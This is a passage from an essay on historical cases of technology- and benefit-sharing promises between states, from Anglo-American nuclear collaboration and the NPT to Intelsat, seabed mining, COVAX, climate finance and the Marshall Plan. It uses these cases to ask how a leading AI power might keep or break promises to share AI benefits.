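A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two men signed a short note, or aide-mémoire, agreeing that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt probably meant this. The State Department's *Editorial note* shows that a few days later Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded that the president was very much in favour of complete interchange with Britain after the war.

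But Roosevelt never told any member of the government about the note, according to Brown. When he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and its notes explain that Secretary of War Stimson had to ask the British for one, and that the Air Ministry photographed theirs and flew it out. In the signalling models, a promise may fail because a later government wants different things, but here the later government did not know what its predecessor had promised.

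### The McMahon Act

In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what this meant. According to Arneson's State Department history of the dispute, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and expected American help. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain was entitled to this help because it had voluntarily given up its own wartime projects. He also complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate on uranium supplies, where they gained, but much less keen where Britain would gain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had suggested otherwise when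 he signed.

Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could be executed. The act allowed for treaties that the Senate had approved and international agreements that Congress approved later, but Roosevelt's wartime promises were neither.

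An earlier draft of the bill would have allowed some exchange with other countries. Brown reports that news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the bill was in Congress and helped those who wanted to keep everything secret. Britain's government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Brown concludes that Britain acted partly from fear of the Soviet Union, but also because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power.

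Uranium was the one thing Britain still had that the Americans needed. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had little immediate use for its half, so its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in November 1947, and four of the five aims Arneson lists concerned uranium.

Senators who had learned of the Quebec Agreement also wanted to end Britain's veto. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of Defense Forrestal records Senator Arthur Vandenberg's warning that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed. Britain, which depended on that aid, gave up the veto in January 1948 and agreed to terms that gave the United States most of the available ore. In return, Britain got information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less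 than Britain would have liked.

The exchange weakened Britain's position in the next round of negotiations. Its uranium stocks fell to what it needed for current operations, so it had little left to withhold. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, but the Americans already had what they wanted from the 1948 deal. The talks stalled in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for Moscow.

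### Why the sharing resumed

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first thermonuclear devices in 1957. In July 1958, after Britain had waited twelve years, Congress changed the law to allow the exchange of weapons data, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored and extended their wartime partnership.

Churchill blamed the long interruption on Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement. In a parliamentary debate in April 1954, he said he had shown McMahon the agreement, and that McMahon had replied that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen it (Hansard, 1954). The meeting took place at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). McMahon later said in public that nobody had disclosed the wartime agreements to the committee that drafted the law. Churchill thought Attlee should have confronted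 the Americans with the document in 1946. Attlee replied that he had no reason to suspect that Truman's officials had kept it from their own senators.

Ignorance may explain why the act made no exception for Britain, but not why the ban lasted so long. Leading senators knew about the Quebec Agreement by 1947 and responded by trying to cancel it. At a July 1949 meeting of the congressional atomic energy committee, Senator Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive", and Senator Millikin thought the United States "held all the aces", according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949). Even if senators had seen the Quebec text in 1946, it might not have changed many votes, since it left post-war commercial benefits to the president. The clear promise of post-war collaboration was in the Hyde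 Park note, but Churchill showed McMahon a different document.

Britain's renewed bargaining power explains more. Under the 1958 amendment, which survives in the US Code's *International cooperation* (2010), the president can exchange weapons data only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain was the only ally that qualified. By then, American secrecy could no longer prevent a British bomb, and British scientists had results to offer in return. But having a bomb was not enough. In the 1954 debate, eighteen months after Britain's first test, Churchill admitted that his government had "no means but friendly persuasion" of obtaining American secrets.

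The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 changed the mood in Washington because it suggested that Soviet missiles were ahead. Prime Minister Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts, and before the end of the month Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to amend the law. The New York Times, in a report preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, credited Sputnik's "indirect assistance" for the administration's decision to fight for the change. But Sputnik sped up a process that had already begun. Brown notes that the US Air Force had decided in 1956 to share some of its targeting plans as British nuclear bombers entered service.

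Congress probably acted in 1958 because of Sputnik, and Britain was the country that benefited because it had bombs of its own. By then Britain had narrowed the gap without closing it, and in Stafford and Trager's model a leader may share with a country in that position. But unlike a recipient of AI benefits, Britain could catch up without breaking its word, because it had never promised to stay out of the field after the war.

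### The Baruch Plan: who would disarm first?

In June 1946, while Congress was still debating the McMahon Act, the United States offered to give up atomic bombs altogether. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had recruited as a diplomat, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. It would have worked in this order:

1. Governments would agree on a system of control and on punishments for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.
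2. An international authority would take control of uranium mines and of plants that could make bomb material, and its inspectors would look for hidden ones.
3. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its remaining knowledge.

Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme and open its territory before the Americans gave up any weapons. If the United States then delayed, Moscow would have no bomb and no programme, and the Americans would know where all the Soviet nuclear facilities were. Even if the Americans did destroy their bombs, their scientists would still know how to build more. The weaker side would therefore have made concessions that were hard to reverse in exchange for a later one that the stronger side could reverse.

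Domestic politics made it hard for the Americans to go first. Time's *international safety in a package* reported that Vandenberg had gone to the White House some months earlier and got Truman to promise not to release any atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect.

The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. It would have banned atomic weapons, destroyed all stocks within three months of ratification and kept the veto, according to an American summary in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. The United States would have given up its only advantage with little protection against a secret Soviet programme, which did exist. In December the UN commission backed the essential principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The vote must have confirmed Moscow's fear that it would always be outvoted in an international authority if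 it had no veto.

The two sides might have taken turns, with the Americans dismantling a few bombs for each Soviet region that inspectors entered. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, which allowed very few steps, and American scientists would still have known how to build more. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway, because the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and mistrust was growing. Truman's administration had lost any hope it had for the plan by mid-1946, so Moscow was right to doubt how much the Americans wanted it to succeed.

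### What the United States did with its monopoly

Cherwell's prediction that the first country with an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world did not come true. The United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it out of eastern Europe. At a conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, joked about whether his American counterpart had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin despite the American nuclear monopoly.

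The monopoly had some deterrent effect. The Americans moved bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis, and in the 1954 debate Attlee agreed with Churchill that the bomb had at first discouraged the Soviet Union from overrunning western Europe. Churchill thought the American lead had brought the West safely through eight dangerous years.

American restraint is weak evidence of how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would behave. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by invading western Europe. American leaders may have held back on principle, but they also had good practical reasons to do so.

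In the same four years, the United States refrained from attacking its rival, the Soviet Union, but cut off its ally, Britain, from information it had promised to share. A state that is ahead may therefore decline to share even if it has no wish to conquer anyone.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

American policy on civilian nuclear technology changed in December 1953, when Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Congress loosened the McMahon Act the next year. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote civilian uses and check that recipients did not divert materials to weapons.

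Competition was one reason for the change. An undated American memorandum in the ICAAD archive warns that countries that could not get reactor technology from the United States were turning to Britain, France and the Netherlands. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's uranium, was among those turning elsewhere. The memorandum predicts that America would take "an awful licking" if the Soviet Union began offering help too. Secrecy was also pushing other countries that might have remained dependent on American reactors to develop their own.

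The countries that turned to Europe didn't need to threaten the United States, because they could buy elsewhere. Leaders in AI could face the same pressure as long as there is more than one supplier. That pressure disappears if one leader gets so far ahead that its rivals have nothing comparable to sell.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made civilian help part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

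Article IV sets no amounts or dates, so it is very hard to break. The benefits members have received vary widely. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which mostly supports projects in areas such as cancer treatment, farming and nuclear safety, had a target of roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions in the early 2020s, for well over a hundred countries. Countries that wanted nuclear power stations generally had to buy them, and only about 30 countries operate any. For most members, Article IV has therefore meant modest aid and permission to trade.

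The suppliers also changed the terms. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of equipment used to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, even to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing. In 2008 the group exempted India from its trade rules at the urging of the United States, although India had never joined the treaty. India could then buy many of the benefits that other countries had received for giving up nuclear weapons, while keeping its own.

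Still, most recipients have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries are capable of building them and only nine have done so. They think civilian assistance was an important reason for restraint in countries such as Egypt. But alliances with a nuclear power also reduced the need for a bomb, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge, and superpower pressure discouraged countries from seeking one. We can't know how much difference Article IV made, because we can't observe the same period without it.

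Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, which gives them some leverage over the nuclear powers. They had more until 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and they had to decide whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely in return for new political commitments, including a ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Without another renewal to withhold, the non-nuclear members could do little except complain.

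Ukraine, another of Stafford and Trager's examples, received a more precise promise. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In January 1994 Russia agreed to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 warheads in that time. Both sides carried out the exchange, and the last warheads left in 1996. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also pledged to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

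Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but it most needed the pledge on its borders after the warheads were gone. This fits the models of repeated exchange, although keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, since it could not readily use them.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The best-known evidence against Atoms for Peace is India's 1974 nuclear test. India made the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but by then India had the plutonium and engineers who knew how to make more.

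Stafford and Trager acknowledge the wider criticism of civilian nuclear aid, citing Fuhrmann's research, which linked such aid to a greater likelihood that a country would pursue weapons, especially if it felt threatened. The aid gives a government trained people, materials and cover for secret work. However, most countries that received aid never built a bomb, and some that did might have asked for aid because they already wanted one.

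A similar difficulty would arise with AI. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology keeps the recipient able to compete, which makes the leader keep its word. The same ability would let the recipient break its own promise, as India did.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In 1994 the United States and North Korea came close to war over a reactor at Yongbyon, whose spent fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant and let inspectors watch them. The United States agreed to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, move towards normal relations, and organise the construction of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.

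The deal had several features that work well in the models. The oil came in regular instalments. North Korea only had to dismantle its old plants as the new reactors were finished, so it could restart them if the Americans defaulted. The deal also protected the Americans, because North Korea would not receive the key nuclear parts of the new reactors until it had satisfied inspectors about its past activities.

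The American side soon fell behind on its commitments. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the agreement. Congress was slow to fund the oil, and shipments often arrived late. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactor project. Disputes and crises delayed it, and builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Washington lifted some sanctions but never established normal relations.

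North Korea had been seeking uranium-enrichment technology from Pakistan since the 1990s, which offered another route to a bomb. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about this and reported that it had admitted to a secret programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the reactor. It tested a bomb in 2006.

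The United States and North Korea each accused the other of breaking the deal first, and both had some justification. It is still unclear whether North Korea would have kept its word if the reactors had arrived on time, because a government that doubted the American promise would have wanted a second route to the bomb as insurance, and so would one that had always intended to cheat.

The Agreed Framework shows that the ability to retaliate is not always enough to make a stronger state keep its promises. Everyone knew North Korea could restart its reactor within months, but the promised light-water reactors still weren't built. The threat could work only on an American government that valued the freeze on plutonium production, and by 2002 President George W. Bush's administration thought the agreement was a bad one. Even so, North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The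 United States paid about $400 million towards the agreement, mostly for oil.

### The Iran deal and snapback

In 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped roughly 98% of its enriched uranium abroad. Inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the other parties then lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. Iran's oil exports more than doubled. But many foreign banks still avoided business with Iran, partly because they feared that the sanctions would return. This fear made the promise of sanctions relief less valuable to Iran even while the United States was keeping it.

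Those fears proved right when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. He restored all the American sanctions by November, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The European governments wanted to continue, but their companies left Iran to avoid losing access to the American financial system. This fits Takei's survey finding that people can trust a country less after it breaks a promise but still be willing to work with it.

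In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Like the Quebec Agreement and the Agreed Framework, the Iran deal was a president's promise that the Senate had not approved as a treaty. Senate approval might have made withdrawal more awkward, but would not have prevented it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it.

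Iran could retaliate, but only slowly. It waited a year, then exceeded the limits in stages, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. This did not win back the sanctions relief, and that month Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites. A recipient of AI benefits would also risk attack if it restarted its AI programme after the leading state broke its promise.

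The agreement did contain one strong enforcement device, the "snapback" clause. Any remaining party could complain that Iran was in serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent this. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, citing the limits Iran had broken since the American withdrawal. The sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China called the move invalid.

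Snapback worked because its designers made the penalty the default, so nobody had to assemble a majority to impose it. But the penalty could only be applied to Iran. If the United States broke the agreement, Iran's only recourse under the agreement was to stop complying. The United States lost no money, technology or vote when it left in 2018.

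## Pledges to share satellites, seabed minerals, vaccines and climate finance

Most of the nuclear deals were about security, and the weaker side usually gave up a weapon or the means to make one. Rich countries have also shared, or promised to share, money and civilian technology, which is closer to what an AI leader would offer. Examples include ownership of communications satellites, the proceeds of seabed mining, Covid-19 vaccines, money for dealing with climate change and Marshall Plan aid to rebuild Europe.

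A leader with a decisive advantage might expect to escape all retaliation, but none of these givers did. In the 1960s the United States needed foreign telephone companies to carry its satellite calls, and in 2009 the rich countries needed China and India to limit their emissions. When a giver in this position breaks a promise, it is most likely because it didn't care enough to keep it. We can therefore learn little from these failures about the effect of dominance, but they are evidence that a promise can fail without it.

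### Intelsat: a leader gives up its majority

In the early 1960s, American companies were years ahead in communications satellites and might have controlled the business worldwide. Instead, in August 1964, the United States joined other countries, mostly allies, in setting up the jointly owned system that became Intelsat. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to what it paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, held 61% for the United States. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each.

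Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. On major questions, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Britain and France together would have been enough. If the members could not settle certain questions about the first satellites within 60 days, Comsat needed only another 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united western Europe could therefore block most major decisions, but on the first satellites it could sometimes only delay them.

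When new countries joined, every existing member's share would shrink in proportion, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total. New members alone could not, therefore, reduce the American share below about 50.6%.

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary, and its members undertook to seek a lasting replacement by January 1970. The replacement, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), came into force three years late, in February 1973. It limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board, however much it had invested, and linked each member's investment to its use of the system. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. The United States could block the first route but could not block the second alone. During the 1970s Comsat handed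 over the management of the system to Intelsat's own staff.

The United States accepted a smaller role partly because it could not run a worldwide network by itself. A transatlantic satellite call needed a ground station at each end, and in most countries a state telephone authority controlled both the station and the traffic. If European governments had sent their calls by undersea cable or built their own satellites, the American system would have earned less. Washington also wanted a Cold War success with developing countries, and it wanted to establish a single American-led system before the Soviet Union could offer a rival.

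It also helped that the other members paid 39% of the original cost, or about $78 million, so the United States was selling shares in a business more than giving anything away. When competing bids were similar, the agreement favoured spreading contracts among the members roughly in line with their shares, but American companies had the most experience and won most of the early work.

The United States was much less generous with rockets, which resemble long-range missiles. The 1964 agreement let members use inventions from Intelsat's new contracts without paying royalties, except those related to launchers. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their own satellite, Symphonie, Washington agreed on condition that they did not use the satellite commercially. This helped persuade European governments to pay for a rocket of their own, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.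 In Justen's terms, the United States shared the benefits of the satellites and some power over their management, but kept the technology that would have made its partners independent.

Joint ownership of advanced AI might be harder to sustain than joint ownership of a satellite network. A satellite network becomes more useful to its leader as more countries join, and each country can withhold its own traffic. A leader that ran its AI systems entirely in its own data centres would need partners less, although at present it would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips and on foreign customers for income.

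### Seabed minerals: a promise cut before it fell due

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1970 the United Nations declared the seabed beyond national waters to be "the common heritage of mankind". Only a few industrial countries had companies that might be able to mine it, so the rest of the world wanted a guaranteed share.

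The Law of the Sea Convention (United Nations, 1982) made an unusually firm promise to share the benefits of seabed mining. Companies would need a contract with a new International Seabed Authority, which would also run its own mining company, the Enterprise. The contract would oblige them to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise started commercial production, and a company that refused could be fined or lose its contract. Companies would also pay the Authority either 5% of the value of their metals, rising to 12% after ten years, or a smaller charge plus a share of their profits.

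President Reagan's administration refused to sign the convention, partly because it made technology transfer compulsory, and most other industrial countries did not ratify it. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They would have run an Authority with little money and no members that owned the technology it was meant to share.

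They agreed to a weaker deal in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which cancelled the technology clause and left the Enterprise and developing countries to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask mining companies and their governments to help. The agreement also replaced the detailed payment terms with a principle that rates should be similar to those for mining on land. Instead of owing $1 million a year from the date of its contract, a company would owe an annual fee only once commercial production began, with the amount still to be decided.

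Governments adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. It applied from 16 November 1994, the day the convention came into force, so the original duty to transfer technology never took effect. In the bargaining models, a leader cuts the recipient's share after power has shifted. The industrial countries were able to cut it before anyone had mined anything, because the promise was worthless without their companies. The United States won most of the changes it had wanted but did not ratify the convention.

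One part of the 1982 bargain survived. A company applying for a site has to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority then chooses which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company has little reason to divide the area unfairly, because it doesn't know which half it will keep. The recipients also get their half when the company signs its contract, long before there is any profit. A similar rule might suit an AI leader that had promised a share of its computing power. The leader could divide its data centres into two groups and let the recipient pick one.

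But a mining site is of little use to a country that cannot mine it. Nauru and Tonga gained access to reserved sites by sponsoring two companies, NORI and TOML, which now belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Both companies have since sued the Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber.

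### Mining outside the convention

The United States has begun to bypass the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, including permits for international waters. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) justified this by citing the need for critical mineral supplies "independent of foreign adversary control".

The order also told officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible, according to a White House fact sheet held by the American Presidency Project. The law firm White & Case's *New Executive Order Seeks to Increase American Extraction of Minerals* suggested that the United States might be setting itself up as an alternative to the Authority. Other countries might then still benefit from American mining, but the US government would decide how much.

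The Metals Company applied in 2025 for American permits for an area that includes seabed covered by its subsidiaries' contracts with the Authority. In 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified its exploration application, an early step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, saying NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

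Other countries have few legal means of claiming a share, because a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental impact in advance. But the paper separates these duties from the convention's rules on who gets the minerals, so the argument would not get anyone a payment.

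Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, instead proposes economic pressure on unregulated miners, similar to the port and trade restrictions that countries already impose on vessels that fish outside international rules. These measures could work if the miners needed foreign ports, refineries or customers. They would have much less effect on a company that could ship its nodules to an American refinery and sell the metal to American buyers.

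Forty-four years after the convention promised a share of the proceeds from seabed mining, no country has received any, because nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, and more than 40 governments supported a moratorium on mining because of the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority's annual session that month ended without agreement on rules for commercial mining, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. Governments negotiated in the 1970s as if mining were about to start, whereas wealth from AI could arrive before anyone had agreed on the rules for sharing it.

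### COVAX: who was first in the queue

Covid-19 vaccines did arrive quickly. In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX, a scheme for buying them jointly. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, so countries could pool their orders across many candidates and still get doses if their own choice failed. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for poorer countries' doses. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

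COVAX was a real example of the insurance described earlier, in which two countries promise to share before either knows who will win. It failed as insurance because rich countries could also insure themselves by buying directly from manufacturers. By mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses this way, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have about 14% of the world's population. Many of these countries also gave money to COVAX, but they no longer needed it to succeed. By the end of that year COVAX had raised only about $2 billion for poorer countries, and by the time it could place large orders, other buyers were ahead of it in the queue.

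COVAX therefore relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government stopped most vaccine exports. The institute had delivered 28 million doses to COVAX, which had been expecting up to 90 million more in March and April. Exports to the scheme did not resume until November. The institute's contract with COVAX did not bind the Indian government, and an AI company's promise would not bind its government either.

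In September 2021, COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. It had delivered a little over 900 million by the end of the year, less than half its target. Supply then grew rapidly. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

Nearly all the promised vaccine doses arrived, but two years late, and many came when they were worth much less. In early 2021, a government that gave away a dose left one of its own citizens unprotected for longer. A year later, rich countries had more vaccine than they could use. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. An AI leader might likewise share models only after newer ones had made them nearly worthless to it. It could then claim to have delivered everything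 it promised, so recipients should ask for a delivery date as well as a quantity.

### Rules for the next pandemic

Developing countries have had some leverage over vaccine makers, because companies need samples of a virus to make a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO agreement on influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts in advance to supply a portion of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. More often, Wiaterek and Snoeij note, countries that provide genetic material get little from the products made with it.

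The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they were produced. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices.

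The condition "as they were produced" matters because it would stop manufacturers from filling every rich country's order first. If a factory made 100 million doses a month, WHO could get 20 million of them that month. If COVAX had held a similar claim on every major manufacturer, it would have depended much less on India.

But governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex with the detailed rules. The Assembly had asked negotiators to prepare the annex for its May 2026 meeting. The agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications, so the 20% share does not yet bind anyone. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026. WHO would have no power to overrule a government that banned exports, as India did in 2021.

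The recipients' leverage may be shrinking too. A laboratory can now publish a virus's genetic sequence online, and companies can design a vaccine from it without receiving a sample, as happened with Covid-19 in January 2020. Once the sequence is public, the country that published it has nothing left to withhold, so developing countries want manufacturers to commit beforehand.

### Climate finance: $100 billion by whose count?

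At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries set a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut their emissions and adapt to climate change. They tied the goal to "meaningful mitigation actions" by the developing countries. The money could come from public or private sources, as grants or loans. The pledge was not legally binding and did not say how much each country owed, so when the total fell short, every donor could blame the others.

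The OECD, which keeps the official count for the donors, put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. Donors passed the target two years late, in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Even with that surplus, they averaged only about $96 billion a year from 2020 to 2022.

Critics think the donors gave much less than this. Loans made up about 69% of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts them at face value. If a government lends $100 million at close to market rates, the full $100 million counts towards the target, even though the borrower has to repay it with interest. Oxfam, which counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift and discounts projects with little connection to the climate, put the real value in 2022 at between $28 billion and $35 billion. In 2015 India's finance ministry disputed the OECD's estimate of $62 billion in climate finance for 2014, saying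 that only $2.2 billion of the money it had examined was credible.

The two sides also disagree about whether the money is new. The Copenhagen text promised "new and additional" resources, but no one agreed on a baseline, so a donor could relabel part of its existing aid as new. The OECD's figures may still be correct, because the pledge was to "mobilise" money, a much looser promise than to give it. An AI leader that promised "$100 billion in AI benefits" could take advantage of similarly loose wording, perhaps by counting free access to its models at full retail price.

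Still, the pledge probably achieved something. The OECD counted $52.4 billion of climate finance in 2013 and more than twice that in 2022. Because the pledge set a round number and a deadline, campaigners and developing countries had a clear failure to complain about every year. In 2021, under pressure over the missed deadline, donors published a plan to reach the target by 2023, and they reached it a year early. We can't tell how much they would have given without the pledge, because demand for clean energy was growing.

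Developing countries had some ways to retaliate. Many made part of their own climate plans conditional on receiving finance, and a threat by India to burn more coal would matter to everyone. But carrying it out would also harm India, and a small island state could not make such a threat.

### Why the Marshall Plan held

The Marshall Plan is the best-known case of a dominant economy sharing its wealth on a large scale. In December 1947 President Truman asked Congress for $17 billion over about four years to rebuild western Europe. The United States provided roughly $13 billion between 1948 and the end of 1951, mostly as grants, before the Korean War shifted American aid towards rearmament. Congress never promised the full $17 billion and voted the money one year at a time, so the Europeans never had to rely on a large payment in the distant future.

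| Pledge | Did recipients get anything in advance? | Legal force | Cost to the giver when due | Recipients' leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Yes, ownership and votes from the start | Binding agreement | Low, because members shared the costs | Strong, since they controlled half of every call |
| Seabed minerals | Only reserved mining sites | Treaty that the United States never joined | None so far, as there has been no mining | Weak, because they lacked the technology |
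| COVAX | No | Contracts that an export ban could override | Very high in 2021, low from 2022 | Very weak |
| Climate finance | No | Political pledge | About 0.2% of donors' income a year | Some, especially for large emitters |
| Marshall Plan | Yearly instalments | American law, with money voted each year | Over 1% of American income a year | Indirect, through American fear of communism |

Legal force made less difference than one might expect. Industrial countries had the seabed treaty rewritten before it took effect, even though it included compulsory dispute settlement and penalties. The climate pledge had neither, but donors eventually met it by their own count. Cost alone doesn't explain which promises were kept either. The United States carried out the Marshall Plan, which cost it about six times as much, relative to its income, as the climate pledge cost its donors. Vaccine deliveries,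 though, sped up once rich countries had doses to spare.

Providing benefits in advance worked better, although it protected only what the recipients already had. The reserved mining sites lasted longer than the duty to transfer technology, and Intelsat's members owned part of each satellite as soon as they had helped pay for it. COVAX had to wait while the countries that had paid manufacturers early got their vaccines first.

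The two promises that givers kept best, Intelsat and the Marshall Plan, were also the ones where the United States most needed the recipients to do well. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on five cases that were chosen because they differ. But it fits the nuclear record, in which Britain got little from the United States until it had something to offer in return.

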